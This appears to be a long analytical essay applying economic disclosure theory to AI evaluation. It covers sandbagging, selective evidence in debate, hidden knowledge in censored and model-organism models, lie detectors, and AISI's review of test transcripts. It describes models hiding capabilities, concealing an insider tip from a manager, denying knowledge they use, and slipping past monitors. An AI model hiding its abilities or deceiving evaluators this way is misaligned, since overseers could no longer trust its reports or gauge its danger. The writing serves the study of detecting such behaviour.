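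An unsupported explanation fails all three tests. To judge a model's account of how it would break into a network, an expert may need as much knowledge as the account is meant to demonstrate. A confident or polished tone is a poor guide to accuracy. Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, points out that AI outputs can signal competence without being accurate, so the user has to check them. The explanation is more useful if it includes something the expert can verify, such as the exact line of code that contains a security hole.

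### Why a model cannot prove that it lacks an ability

People can prove that they speak Hungarian by speaking it, but nothing they say can prove that they don't. Similarly, an AI model that has an ability can demonstrate it or hold it back, while a model that lacks the ability can only fail to demonstrate it. A demonstration therefore shows that the model has the ability, but without one, the model may lack the ability or be hiding it.

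One example is enough to show that a model can do something. Showing that it can't would require ruling out every combination of prompt, tools and number of attempts, and each failure tests only one.

A model can sometimes prove that a task is impossible. If an evaluator asks for two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,053, the model can prove that none exist, because 8,053 is prime. This proof shows that no one could do the task. But if a problem does have a solution, the model cannot prove that it was unable to find it. Evaluators need other evidence of inability, such as the model's size or what its developer trained it on.

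### When the model wants to look capable

Suppose an evaluator sets five problems of increasing difficulty, and a model's level is the number of the hardest problem it can solve. Solving problem 3 proves that a model is at level 3 or higher, but no answer can prove that it is at level 3 or lower. The certificates in the earlier five-grade example stated an exact grade, but these solutions establish only a minimum, like the label "at least six" on Grossman's box of apples.

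This one-sided evidence is enough to reveal the level of a model that wants to look capable. A level 4 model that stopped after problem 3 would look like a level 3 model, so it also solves problem 4. An evaluator who sees the first four problems solved and the fifth unanswered can conclude that the model is at level 4. Demanding artifacts makes silence informative here for the same reason as in Grossman's example, provided the other premises also hold.

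The same reasoning applies to companies that want to look capable. On October 26, 2026, OpenAI said that its model had proved that Yang-Mills theory, a framework behind much of modern physics, has a rigorous mathematical foundation. According to Hindustan Times, the company withheld the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it. A skeptic would infer that OpenAI did not yet have a proof that would satisfy outsiders, since showing one would have ended the doubts. OpenAI had retracted three of its October papers over a sign error, so it may have been cautious. That explanation is compatible with the skeptic's inference, because a company that fears another retraction isn't sure of its proof. The committee said that it wanted to be convinced the proof was correct before releasing it.

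### When the model wants to look incapable

Now suppose that the five problems test a dangerous skill, and that every model benefits if the evaluator expects its level to be low. A model at any level can leave all five problems unsolved, and none gains by solving any. If the five levels are equally common, the average level of the silent models is 3. The capable models have reason to hide the solutions that would inform the evaluator.

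A level 1 model has reason to distinguish itself from the level 5 models, but no solution can prove that it is at level 1 *or lower*. Solving problem 1 only proves that it is at least at level 1. An evaluator who assumes the worst will treat all the silent models as level 5, which overestimates them by two levels on average and the weakest by four.

The test can still be worth running. If a model solves problem 5, whether because it made no attempt to appear safe or because it didn't recognize the test, the evaluator knows that the danger is real. Unsolved problems can't provide the same certainty that a model is safe.

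### How much a success leaves open

Even when an AI system succeeds at a task, the result shows only the minimum it can do. The first Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis ran to 17 million lines, and volunteers who tried to strip out unused code could cut it by at most about 8%. Within days, the Anthropic researcher Luke Sernau, working with colleagues and Claude, produced a version of about 76,000 lines, less than 1/200 of the original length, partly by finding new arguments for some steps. The length of the first proof was therefore a poor guide to how concise a proof Claude and its users could produce.

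A model's best work is usually a fair guide to its ability when its goal is to look capable, because holding back would work against that goal. If its goal is to look weak, its best work shows only the minimum it can do, and its actual ability may be far higher. It might solve the easier problems to make its failures on the harder ones more convincing. This requires some control over its performance, but van der Weij and colleagues found that models can aim for a particular score.

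A single success also does not show how reliable the model is. One working program could come from a model that succeeds every time or from one that succeeds once in fifty attempts, so an evaluator has to count attempts as well as successes to tell which.

### Choosing which true evidence to show

Checking each piece of evidence doesn't reveal what the respondent left out. Suppose a model reviews a program with ten security holes and hands over working attacks on seven of them. All seven pass the check, and the questioner may conclude that the model has been thorough.

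Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, study this kind of freedom in debate, a proposed method of supervising AI systems in which they argue opposite sides before a judge with fewer resources. In one of their examples, a debater has to establish that a bridge is unsafe but also secretly aims to suggest that neglected maintenance caused the damage. Several sets of accurate evidence would win the debate, and the debater picks one that points to maintenance. The judge correctly concludes that the bridge is unsafe, but may also come to believe that neglected maintenance was the cause, which neither side debated.

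A search problem in the paper's appendix shows how much a choice between correct answers can convey. The task is to find any one of several marked entries in a long list. Either a quarter or three quarters of the marked entries are in the second half of the list, and an observer considers these two possibilities equally likely. If a program searches at random and returns an entry from the second half, the observer should raise the probability that most of the marked entries are there from 50% to 75%. If the program always returns an entry from the second half, its answer is just as correct but gives no evidence about where most of the marked entries are. An observer who assumes a random search will still raise the probability to 75%.

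The main result concerns a debate about a long computation. At each step, one debater reports the probability that the next digit is a 1. The other can challenge the report, and the judge then checks only that step. The first debater can nudge every report by a small amount Δ, up or down depending on a hidden yes-or-no fact. If Δ is small enough, this barely changes its chance of winning. But the information about the hidden fact in the judge's record grows at least in proportion to

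Δ² × number of steps

until it levels off. Nudges that are too small to challenge individually can therefore convey a lot over a long debate.

Holland and colleagues partly fix this by letting the opponent also challenge the average error over a run of recent steps, though this gives the judge more work. Random errors tend to cancel out but a steady nudge does not, so averaging over 100 steps can reveal a nudge about a tenth as large as checking a single step can. They prove that when the claim under debate is true, a debater that doesn't nudge its reports still wins at least 60% of the time, while one whose steady nudge is large enough to detect wins less than 1% of the time.

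These theorems concern an idealized debate, and Holland and colleagues did not test them on language models. They also concern how much a debater reveals, while a questioner looking for hidden knowledge cares about what a respondent withholds. Still, a respondent that can choose among acceptable answers can use that choice to reveal or withhold information, and looking for patterns across its answers may help in both cases. If the model that reviewed the software found hard-to-find holes everywhere except in the login code, that would be suspicious even if every hole it reported was real. The questioner can also limit the model's choice by specifying which parts of the program it must cover.

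### Requiring evidence with every answer

A questioner could reject any answer that comes without something to check. Hila calls this "evidence-gated prompting" and lists two other ways to get verifiable outputs from AI: repeated checks, which may use other AI agents, and records of where information came from. Hila applies Grossman's and Milgrom's argument to AI, defining verifiable disclosure as artifacts that minimize the work a user must do to check an output.

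Hila names evidence-gated prompting but does not develop or test it. A workable version would have to specify in advance what counts as evidence and have someone other than the model check it. For a programming task, the evidence might be code that passes hidden tests. For a factual question, it might be a quotation that the questioner can look up, though the model could still choose a favorable source. A strict rule would also discard some useful answers that nobody can check yet, such as a warning that a plan seems likely to fail.

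Hila is concerned with the conflict between AI companies and their users. Companies profit from heavy use, and Hila argues that they may do better by making answers look trustworthy than by making them checkable. Such a company wants its model to look capable, so requiring evidence could work well. If users stopped accepting fluent answers without evidence, companies whose models could supply it would gain by doing so, and users could draw their own conclusions about companies that supplied none.

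But users may not keep this up. Hila expects people who care mostly about speed to come to accept answers with little checking, and thinks competition could push those who are more careful to do the same. This prediction comes from theory, but it is plausible given how trusting the receivers were in Jin, Luca and Martin's disclosure experiments. Hila proposes that institutions set standards of evidence, so that checking does not depend on each user's patience.

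Institutional standards would not help with a model that pretends to be incapable. If an evaluator requires evidence for "I can't do this", honest and dishonest models will both fail to provide it.

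## When the model may not know the answer

The unraveling argument also assumes that the questioner knows the respondent has the evidence. Grossman's apple seller has counted the apples, and the buyers know it. If some sellers had never counted theirs, buyers could no longer conclude that an unlabeled box was empty.

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, sought to explain why company managers often withhold forecasts whose release wouldn't harm the business. One explanation is that investors don't know whether a manager has a forecast, and a manager without one cannot prove it. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, developed this idea. Investors who hear nothing can't tell whether the manager has no forecast or an unfavorable one, so some managers can withhold bad news.

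### How a small doubt protects withholding

Suppose a company asks a coding model for the results of any tests it ran on a program it has just written. With probability p, the model did run tests and has a log showing the share the program passed, which is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The model can show the log or withhold it but can't alter it, and its goal is to make the company expect a high score. If the model ran no tests, it has no log and can't prove that none exists.

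If every model with a log showed it, only models that had run no tests would be silent. Their programs would pass half the tests on average, so the company would expect a silent model's program to score 0.5. Any model whose log showed a score below 0.5 would then do better by withholding it. Full disclosure therefore cannot be an equilibrium, however unlikely it is that a model ran no tests.

As models with low scores go silent, the company's valuation of silence falls. It settles at a threshold, t, where a model with a score of exactly t does equally well by showing its log or withholding it. The company's valuation of silence must therefore equal t. The silent models consist of those with no log (a share 1 − p of all models, with an average score of 0.5) and those with a score below t (a share pt, with an average of t/2), so

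t = [(1 − p) × 0.5 + pt × t/2] ÷ [(1 − p) + pt]

Multiplying both sides by the denominator and collecting terms gives

pt² + 2(1 − p)t − (1 − p) = 0

and the solution between 0 and 1 is

t = s / (1 + s), where s is the square root of 1 − p

The same s turns out to be the share of all models that stay silent.

| Probability that the model has a log (p) | Models withhold scores below (t) | Share of all models that are silent | Share of silent models that are hiding a log |
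|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 32% | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |

The threshold falls slowly because it depends on the square root of the probability that the model has no log. When p rises from 0.9 to 0.99, models without a log become ten times rarer, but the threshold falls only from 0.24 to 0.09. To bring it down to 0.01, the company would have to be about 99.99% sure that the model had a log.

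At p = 0.99, one model in a hundred lacks a log, but ten in a hundred are silent. The company can work out that nine of those ten are hiding a score below 0.09. It still can't treat silence as a 0, because the tenth has an expected score of 0.5, which raises the group's average to 0.09. A model whose program failed every test can therefore stay silent and be credited with 0.09 instead of 0.

Greater skepticism about silence would not make the company's estimates more accurate. Smith cites a result that the equilibrium value is the lowest average the silent group could have under any pattern of withholding. If the company treated silence as a 0, models with logs would show their logs, and only models that had run no tests would stay silent. The company would then underestimate those models by half the scale on average.

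None of this depends much on the details of the example. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* (Hummel, Morgan and Stocken, 2017) allows for truthful but vague statements and a wide range of motives, and proves that full disclosure is never an equilibrium when the receiver doubts whether the sender knows anything. The sender's motives do affect what stays hidden. A manager who only wants a high share price withholds the worst news. A manager whose interests roughly match the investors' discloses extremely bad news and withholds moderately bad news. If a coding model resembled this second manager, it would report a disaster but not a mediocre result, so its silence would be mildly reassuring.

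A questioner can sometimes discover later that a model withheld a result. Suppose p is 0.9 and a model stays silent about a score of 0.2. Customers then complain, and the company lowers its estimate to 0.1. The model now gains by showing its log, but the date on the log shows that it already had the result when it stayed silent. Jung and Kwon point out that investors can catch managers in the same way, when managers respond to bad news from elsewhere by releasing less negative information.

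The excuse of having no evidence also becomes less believable over time. *Not Only What But also When* (Guttman, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2011) studies managers who may receive two pieces of information over two periods. If a manager discloses one piece early and nothing afterwards, investors grow more pessimistic about the missing piece as time passes, because the manager has had longer to obtain it. Similarly, a company might excuse a model for having no test results after a minute, but less readily after a day.

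According to Smith, Dye's model suits drug companies, whose trial results arrive at times outsiders can't predict. It fits earnings forecasts less well, because a firm surely has some information about its earnings. A coding model resembles the earnings case if its company records every command it runs. The company would then know whether the model had run tests, and the original unraveling argument would apply again. What a model learned from its training data is more like the drug case, because there is no such record of it.

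### Who is more suspicious of silence

Intuitively, someone who expects more evidence will be more suspicious when it doesn't appear. Criminal lawyers call this the "CSI effect", and one study found that jurors who knew more about forensics were less likely to convict on the same evidence. Rappoport (2025), in *Evidence and skepticism in verifiable disclosure games*, works out exactly when this intuition holds.

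Rappoport starts from who can pass for whom. A respondent of type A can pass for type B if it can show everything that B can show and leave out the rest. One questioner, f, expects more evidence than another, g, if for every such pair

f(A) / f(B) ≥ g(A) / g(B)

where f(A) is the probability that f assigns to type A, and so on. Rappoport proves that f then responds less favorably than g to every possible disclosure, provided the two share the same preferences, whatever those are. The reverse is also true. If f is at least as unfavorable as g after every disclosure, under any preferences they might share, then f must expect more evidence in this sense. (Both results concern the equilibrium that is best for the questioner, and the second requires that f and g consider the same types possible.)

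In the coding example, a model with a log can appear to have none. Raising p from 0.9 to 0.99 makes every score more likely relative to having no log, and the value of silence falls, as the theorem predicts. A model therefore benefits if the company believes it rarely tests its code, even though it also benefits if the company thinks the code is good.

Someone who expects more evidence on average won't always be more suspicious that the model is hiding some. Suppose the model may have run zero, one or two sets of tests, each producing a log. Alice puts the chances at 40%, 20% and 40%, and Bob puts them at 20%, 40% and 40%. Bob expects more logs on average, and he is more suspicious if the model shows none. But if the model shows one log, Alice has more reason to suspect that it is hiding a second, because she initially thought two logs were twice as likely as one, while Bob thought they were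 equally likely.

A reputation for honesty makes questioners less skeptical of silence. If the company believes that half of all models always show whatever they have, silence is more likely to come from a model with nothing to show. At p = 0.9, this raises the value of silence from 0.24 to about 0.30. Only dishonest models with scores below 0.30 benefit, because honest ones show their logs regardless.

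### When the question is whether the model knows

An evaluator often cares less about what the evidence contains than about whether the model has some knowledge or ability at all. Let k be the evaluator's prior probability that it does. Let w be the probability of a non-answer from a model that knows, and u the probability of one from a model that doesn't. After a non-answer, the probability that the model knows is

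kw / [kw + (1 − k)u]

This is another form of the earlier likelihood-ratio calculation. The ratio is w/u, so a non-answer raises the evaluator's estimate only if w is larger than u.

A model without the ability can never succeed at some tasks, such as producing a working attack on a secure program. For these tasks, u = 1 and a failure cannot raise the estimate that the model has the ability. How far the estimate falls depends on w, the chance that a capable model would fail or hold back. If the evaluator starts at k = 0.6, a failure lowers the estimate to 0.57 when w = 0.9 and to 0.13 when w = 0.1.

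When an ignorant model could try to answer a question, a refusal can be evidence that the model knows the answer. Suppose an evaluator asks a company's chatbot for the date of an unannounced product launch, and thinks there is a 30% chance that the chatbot has seen the date (k = 0.3). A chatbot that has seen it would refuse to say 80% of the time (w = 0.8). One that hasn't would usually guess, and would refuse only 20% of the time (u = 0.2). A refusal then raises the probability that the chatbot knows the date from 0.3 to 0.63.

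A chatbot could avoid this by imitating one that doesn't know. If it still hides the date 80% of the time, but invents a date in four out of five of those cases and refuses in the fifth, it refuses only 16% of the time overall. A refusal then lowers the evaluator's estimate from 30% to about 26%. So a refusal reveals hidden knowledge only if the model hides it clumsily, or if its training or instructions make it refuse whether or not that is the best disguise.

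The evaluator also needs to know how often models guess when they lack an answer. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark that measures something close to this. It asks difficult factual questions and penalizes wrong answers, and its "hallucination rate" is the share of cases in which a model guesses wrongly when it doesn't know the answer. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025), the company behind the benchmark, reported that even the best models scored only slightly above 0 on the benchmark, meaning they gave barely more right answers than wrong ones.

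Models have improved a great deal since then. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard now ranks Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first with a score of 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Claude Fable 5.1 answers 68% of the questions correctly, more than any other model. If the score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, it gets about 22% wrong and declines or only partly answers the remaining 10% or so. So when it doesn't answer correctly, it gives a wrong answer about two-thirds of the time, and u is at most about 0.3.

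That figure will not apply to every model or subject. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, has the lowest hallucination rate, so its "I don't know" is stronger evidence of ignorance than the same reply from a model that usually guesses. If the chatbot in the launch-date example admitted ignorance 90% of the time instead of 20%, the probability that it knows the answer after refusing would be 28%, not 63%. Teaching models to admit ignorance is good for their users, but it also makes it harder to tell when a model is hiding something.

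### What it means for a model to know something

These calculations assume that a model either knows something or doesn't, but language models often know something only partly. A model may correctly name the club where the band Oasis played its first gig, yet fail to name Oasis when asked which band played its first gig at that club.

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, measured how often this happens, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and more than 4 million answers from 13 models. A model "encodes" a fact if it can supply the fact in at least one of two tasks that begin with the passage leading up to it in the original text. It "knows" the fact only if it can answer all four questions about it without that passage. Two of the questions run in the same direction as the original sentence and two run in reverse, and the model must answer each one correctly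 in more than half of eight attempts.

The leading models tested, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, encoded 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 26–34% of the facts when they had to answer directly. They still failed on 11–12% when they could write out some reasoning first.

Models failed to recall encoded facts more often when the facts were obscure or the question was reversed. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of facts from rarely visited Wikipedia pages, nearly as many as from popular ones, but could directly recall only 63% of those it had encoded, against 85% for popular pages. GPT-5 recalled 83% of encoded facts when the question ran in the original direction and 74% when it ran in reverse. With multiple-choice questions, models handled the reverse direction about as well as the original or better, so they could often recognize answers they couldn't produce. Changing only the phrasing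 made no significant difference in any of 104 statistical tests. An evaluator who rewords a question may therefore learn less than one who reverses it or supplies some context.

Such failures can look like withholding. Suppose a model encodes 96% of the facts on some subject, never hides anything, and fails on 26% of encoded facts in reverse questions, as GPT-5 did. If it fails on a reverse question, the probability that it nevertheless encodes the fact is

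(0.96 × 0.26) / (0.96 × 0.26 + 0.04) = 0.86

An evaluator who later elicited the fact with a better prompt might conclude that the model had been withholding it, when the model had only failed to retrieve it. A model can withhold an answer only if it could have given that answer in the same situation. To interpret a non-answer, the evaluator should therefore set k to the probability that the model could have answered that question in that setting, which is lower than the probability that the fact is somewhere in the model.

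Some facts are almost impossible to get from a model by asking. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben-David and colleagues (2025) trained a simple classifier to judge from a model's internal activity whether an answer was correct. In extreme cases, the classifier ranked the right answer above all the wrong ones, yet the model practically never produced it in 1,000 attempts. They call this "hidden knowledge", but nothing in the experiment gave the model a reason to hide anything. Calderon and colleagues suggest that the right context might bring out at least some of this knowledge.

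### How well models judge their own knowledge

An honest "I don't know" can also be mistaken. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier finding that a model appears to recognize whether it knows about a person or thing through a separate mechanism from those that retrieve the facts. If recognition and retrieval don't match, a model could deny knowledge it has or claim knowledge it lacks without intending to deceive. The paper also reviews more encouraging research, in which larger models assigned fairly accurate probabilities to their answers when the question had the right format, and models learned through training to decline questions they would have gotten wrong.

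Judging one's abilities in advance may be harder. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025, *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*) asked models to estimate their chance of success on each of 1,140 programming tasks, and separately had them attempt the tasks. Every model overestimated its success rate. Most were better than chance at giving higher estimates to tasks they could do than to tasks they couldn't. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this, although Claude models improved as they became more capable.

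In a second experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered the models a series of contracts that paid $1 for a success and cost $1 for a failure. They chose tasks so that each model could do about half of them. The models' decisions were close to rational given their own estimates of success, but those estimates were too high, so many accepted work they couldn't do. Some, including the Claude Sonnet models, accepted fewer contracts as they learned from their failures. But on longer tasks, the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked.

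The newest models in these experiments were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025, so current models may judge themselves better. But the results show how an honest model can look like it is sandbagging. A model that predicts success and then fails seems to be holding back, but it may have been overconfident. Overconfidence also leads models to attempt tasks beyond their ability, so where overconfidence is common, a refusal is more suspicious than a failed attempt.

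### Asking models whether they sandbag

An evaluator could simply ask a model whether it sandbags. In *Did you lie?*, an AISI study, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) asked five ordinary models and five model organisms the same 11 yes-or-no questions, most of them about sandbagging. The model organisms were models that researchers had trained to sandbag in order to test detection methods against a known truth.

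Two of the ordinary models, both made by Meta, confessed to things they hadn't done. Llama 3.1 8B wrongly answered yes to six of the questions and Llama 3.3 70B to three. Llama 3.3 70B said it had learned in training to imitate a weaker model on evaluations and to underperform strategically on some of them, and that it sandbagged on certain hacking challenges when it had tools. The other three ordinary models, Google's Gemma 3 27B and OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, made no such mistakes.

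All five model organisms correctly answered yes when asked whether they had learned to underperform strategically on certain evaluations. But Llama 3.3 70B, the model researchers built them from, also answers yes without the extra training. For this family of models, a yes to that question has a likelihood ratio of about 1, so it doesn't help the evaluator tell which models have learned to underperform.

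The organisms were also unreliable about the details. A secret password changed how three of them behaved on evaluations. When asked whether a password changed their behavior, two of the three answered yes, but they answered no to a similar question that mentioned evaluations and sandbagging. The third answered no to both. Another organism answered yes to seven false suggestions, including that its training had taught it to attack humanity. Ordinary Llama 3.3 70B was just as sensitive to wording on another subject. It said it had a "hidden objective" but denied having a "secret objective".

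The models may have made these errors without lying. The AISI researchers who trained the organisms wrote that the models "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging." A model can learn to give weak answers under certain conditions without learning any description of what it is doing. A "no" from such a model would be false but not a lie, and a "yes" might be little more than agreement with the question.

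False confessions may be mainly a weakness of older models. Cooney and colleagues also asked 40 questions about each of four other bad habits, such as inventing citations. Llama 3.3 70B falsely confessed on 17.5–20% of these questions, while two newer Qwen models from Alibaba did so on at most 2.5%. This makes the newer models' confessions more credible but is little evidence that their denials are true.

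A lie detector might help if it could tell whether a model believed its own answer. Cooney and colleagues tested four detectors, first on models instructed to lie and then on 13 new model organisms that had learned to lie in training. They averaged each detector's success rates on lies and on honest answers, so guessing would score 0.5. Three detectors used the model's internal activity or the probabilities it assigned to its answers, and their median scores fell from 0.81–0.85 on the first group to 0.50–0.65 on the second. The fourth detector, an AI judge that read the models' written reasoning, still scored 0.82, but it had an advantage because the researchers had kept only cases in which the reasoning revealed the hidden belief.

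This advantage is hard to avoid. To show that a model organism is lying, researchers first have to show what it believes, which is a form of lie detection. Their tests can therefore include only beliefs that some method can already reveal, and a detector that does well on those may still miss the beliefs a model hides best.

Another common way to establish what a model believes is to ask the same question in a harmless context. One of the tests in Liars' Bench, a collection for evaluating lie detectors, labels an answer a lie if the model is right under several harmless framings and wrong under a harmful one. Its questions come from WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge. Cooney and colleagues had another AI model check WMDP's answer key, spot-checked the results by hand, and concluded that about a third of the questions may have faulty answers. In that test's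 samples from Llama 3.3 70B, their checker disagreed with the official answer in 13% of the cases labeled honest and 34% of those labeled lies, so some of the supposed lies may be correct answers.

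## Trained refusals and silence that is not calculated

The unraveling argument also assumes that the respondent anticipates how the questioner will react. Grossman's apple seller thinks about what buyers will infer from an unlabeled box. An AI model may be silent simply because its developer trained it to decline a type of request.

A calculated refusal depends on what the model knows and on what the questioner will conclude. A trained refusal depends only on the question.

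### Refusing a whole subject

Suppose a model refuses 95% of questions about pathogens, equally often when it knows the answer and when it doesn't. The likelihood ratio of a refusal is then 1, so a refusal should not change the questioner's belief about whether the model knows the answer. The same holds for any other refusal rate that doesn't depend on the model's knowledge.

Developers may have good reason to want a system to refuse certain questions whatever the true answer is. A press officer who denies false rumors but says "no comment" to true ones soon reveals which rumors are true. The obvious remedy is to say "no comment" to all of them.

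Skepticism does not change the behavior of a model that refuses by rule. In the five-grade example, respondents with a 4 or a 5 disclosed because a low valuation of silence hurt them. If models refuse by rule, the silent ones have an average grade of 3 however harshly the questioner judges them. A questioner who values their silence at 1 underestimates them by two grades on average and gets no extra disclosure.

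Most training is less thorough than this. In the launch-date example, a refusal raised the probability that the chatbot had seen the date from 30% to 63%. Suppose its developer also trains it to decline all questions about unannounced products, and the training takes effect 90% of the time. The chatbot now refuses 98% of the time if it has seen the date, up from 80%, and 92% if it hasn't, up from 20%. A refusal now raises the probability only from 30% to 31%.

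Trained refusals also make it easier for models that do calculate to hide unfavorable evidence. In the earlier example of test logs, 10% of models had no log, which let the others withhold any score below 0.24. The algebra is the same if every model has a log but 10% refuse by rule to discuss their tests, whatever the score. The unraveling still stops at 0.24, even though the questioner can be certain that the evidence exists.

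### Censored models

Chinese developers train their models to censor politically sensitive subjects, such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests and the treatment of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) used these models to study concealment that nobody had created for an experiment.

The researchers had an AI model write 80 questions on each of 12 sensitive subjects. Qwen3-32B, a model from Alibaba, then answered each question five times. They kept 90 of the questions with the least accurate answers for the main test. They also compiled more than 1,500 facts that a good answer might contain, drawing them from an uncensored OpenAI model and checking them with a Google model.

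The Qwen models refused some questions, deflected others and often stated falsehoods. Qwen3 usually gave false answers about the Uyghurs but occasionally gave accurate ones, so it evidently had the information.

A smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, correctly supplied 26% of the facts over ten answers to each question. After further training on general examples of honesty, it supplied 73%. The examples had nothing to do with the censored subjects, so the model must already have had the extra facts. Two simpler methods, which only change the form of the conversation, also worked well on three much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1. No method stopped the false answers completely.

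This censorship looks more like a habit than a calculation. Further training on ordinary chat data made the models more truthful, and so did filling the earlier part of the conversation with unrelated exchanges. Neither changes what a respondent gains by staying silent, so a calculating respondent would have had no reason to become more open.

When the researchers showed a model its own answers and presented them as another model's, it could tell true answers from false ones almost as well as the uncensored model could. But when they asked Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking directly whether its last response had been inaccurate or biased, it said yes more often after truthful answers than after false ones. This also suggests that the false answers were not part of a plan to deceive, since a model with such a plan would presumably keep better track of which answers were false.

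The researchers favored questions that drew a mix of true and false answers over questions that the models always refused. The study therefore provides more evidence about false answers than about blanket refusals, and the 26% figure is not an estimate of how much these models censor in general.

A refusal from a model trained to avoid a topic is good evidence of its developer's rules, but poor evidence of whether it knows a particular fact. A questioner who took every refusal about Tiananmen Square as a sign of knowledge would usually be right, but mainly because large models are likely to know the basic facts about such a famous event. The same inference could easily be wrong about an obscure detail.

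### Models trained to keep a secret

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, made sure of what their models knew by planting the secrets themselves. They trained three types of model organism to use a piece of information while refusing to reveal it. A second, smaller AI model, the auditor, then tried to guess each secret:

| Secret | What the model did with it | What the auditor had to guess |
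|---|---|---|
| A word, such as "gold" | Gave hints about the word but never said it | The word, in one guess |
| A coded instruction in the prompt, such as to reply in Polish | Followed the instruction but would not reveal it | The instruction, in five guesses |
| The user's gender | Gave advice that suited the user's gender but denied knowing it | Male or female, in one guess |

The researchers checked that the models had learned their secrets by setting them tasks that required the information. The trained models did about as well as original models that had the secret in their prompts, and far better than original models without it, which performed at or near chance.

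Prefill attacks, which supply the start of the model's reply, were among the most successful methods in all three settings. Methods that examined the model's internal activity also consistently helped the auditor, but not as much.

The third model's statement "I have no information about your gender" is false every time, but nothing suggests that the model predicted how a questioner would interpret it. The researchers had included probing questions in the training, and the model learned to answer them by denying its knowledge. It still gave advice that suited the user's gender, which a model carefully concealing that knowledge would have avoided.

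Planted secrets may be unusually easy to extract. Having the model write the user's side of the conversation worked well on these models, but it made the censored Qwen models' answers less honest when Casademunt and colleagues tried it. A questioner who tested a method only on planted secrets could therefore be too confident that a model had nothing more to reveal.

### AISI's review of its old tests

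If calculated silence were common, some of it should appear in the records of real evaluations. In research notes introduced by Bloom and Cooney, AISI staff describe looking for it in 2,700 transcripts of tests they ran between January and March 2025, in which models used tools to carry out tasks. Claude Sonnet 4 read each transcript and looked for deliberate underperformance, signs that the tested model had recognized the test, and refusals that might mask sandbagging.

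| Behavior | Transcripts flagged | Confirmed by human readers |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbagging | 12 | 0 |
| Recognizing the test | 17 | 2 |
| Refusal | 16 | 3 |

AISI calls what it found "soft refusals", so the only confirmed unwillingness in these tests was ordinary, though we can't learn much about its causes from only three cases.

The finding on sandbagging depends on how well the monitor detects it. Before the review, the staff tried the monitor on about 100 transcripts in which they had told models to refuse, underperform or show awareness of the test, and it caught 84% of the planted sandbagging. Assuming it did equally well on the real transcripts, it would have had about a 95% chance of catching at least one case even if only 1 transcript in 750 contained sandbagging.

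But the instructions for planted sandbagging told the model to leave notes about its strategy. A model that sandbagged without such notes would be harder to catch. In another of the AISI experiments, researchers told Llama 3.3 70B to do badly on hacking puzzles without asking it to be subtle. A monitor reading its reasoning ranked a sandbagged transcript as more suspicious than an honest one only 74% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Some sandbagging looked like honest failure, and honest models sometimes gave up and guessed, which looked deliberate.

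The review is therefore good evidence against widespread sandbagging that models reasoned about openly in early 2025, but weak evidence about sandbagging they didn't reason about openly. It also predates Claude Mythos Preview, which deliberately chose a worse submission.

### Responding to what the questioner knows

Other experiments have found that models change what they hide depending on what the other side knows. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, gave two models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, the role of Alpha, an automated stock trader. Alpha has traded on a secret tip about a merger and now has to say whether it had inside information. Alpha's manager, Amy, already knows about the tip in one version and knows only what Alpha reports in the other. Before each model answered, Shkolnikov measured how strongly it favored the concealing answer.

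Gemma's preference for concealment was 33 percentage points higher when Amy didn't know about the tip than when she did, and Qwen's was 13 points higher. A calculating respondent would behave this way, because hiding the tip from someone who already knows about it is pointless. However, the size of the effect depended heavily on wording. It was 59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen when the question was framed positively, but only 8 points and 1 point when framed negatively.

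Other results fit a calculating respondent less well. The models concealed more when the prompt said that Alpha's objective was to maximize returns, which makes sense if concealment protects the profits. But with positive framing they also concealed slightly more, by 3 points for Gemma and 4 for Qwen, when concealment would forfeit the profits. (Shkolnikov treats this comparison as exploratory, since checks suggested that the models had not represented the payoffs reliably.)

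The models also had trouble working out a strategy from a goal. One prompt told Alpha to preserve its gains and warned that naming a non-public source would reverse the trade. A second prompt added the tactic of telling Amy that the trade resulted from public analysis, which increased the preference for concealment by about 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen. Grossman's seller, by contrast, works out what to say and what to leave out from the incentives alone.

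Shkolnikov stresses that none of this establishes that the models had deceptive aims of their own, since the goal could have come from the prompt or from training. Where the goal came from matters less for unraveling, which only requires the respondent's silence to follow its incentives.

In a separate experiment, Shkolnikov showed that a model can appear to be keeping a secret when it has none. The prompt told the models to secretly choose one of ten options and reply only "DONE". Every run contained the same text up to that point, so no run could contain a choice that the others lacked. When Shkolnikov later asked for the choice, the answers ranged across all ten options. When the prompt instead specified the secret choice, the models almost always reported it.

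Haroen, Lorkowski and colleagues (2026) tested sandbagging more directly in *Propensities Please*. They prompted Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model, to act as a model organism with a hidden goal, and gave it ordinary data-analysis questions. In one condition, a note said that the task was a proxy for dangerous capabilities and that evaluators would treat a high score as a sign that the model could sabotage research. Kimi sandbagged on 43% of the questions with the note and on none without it.

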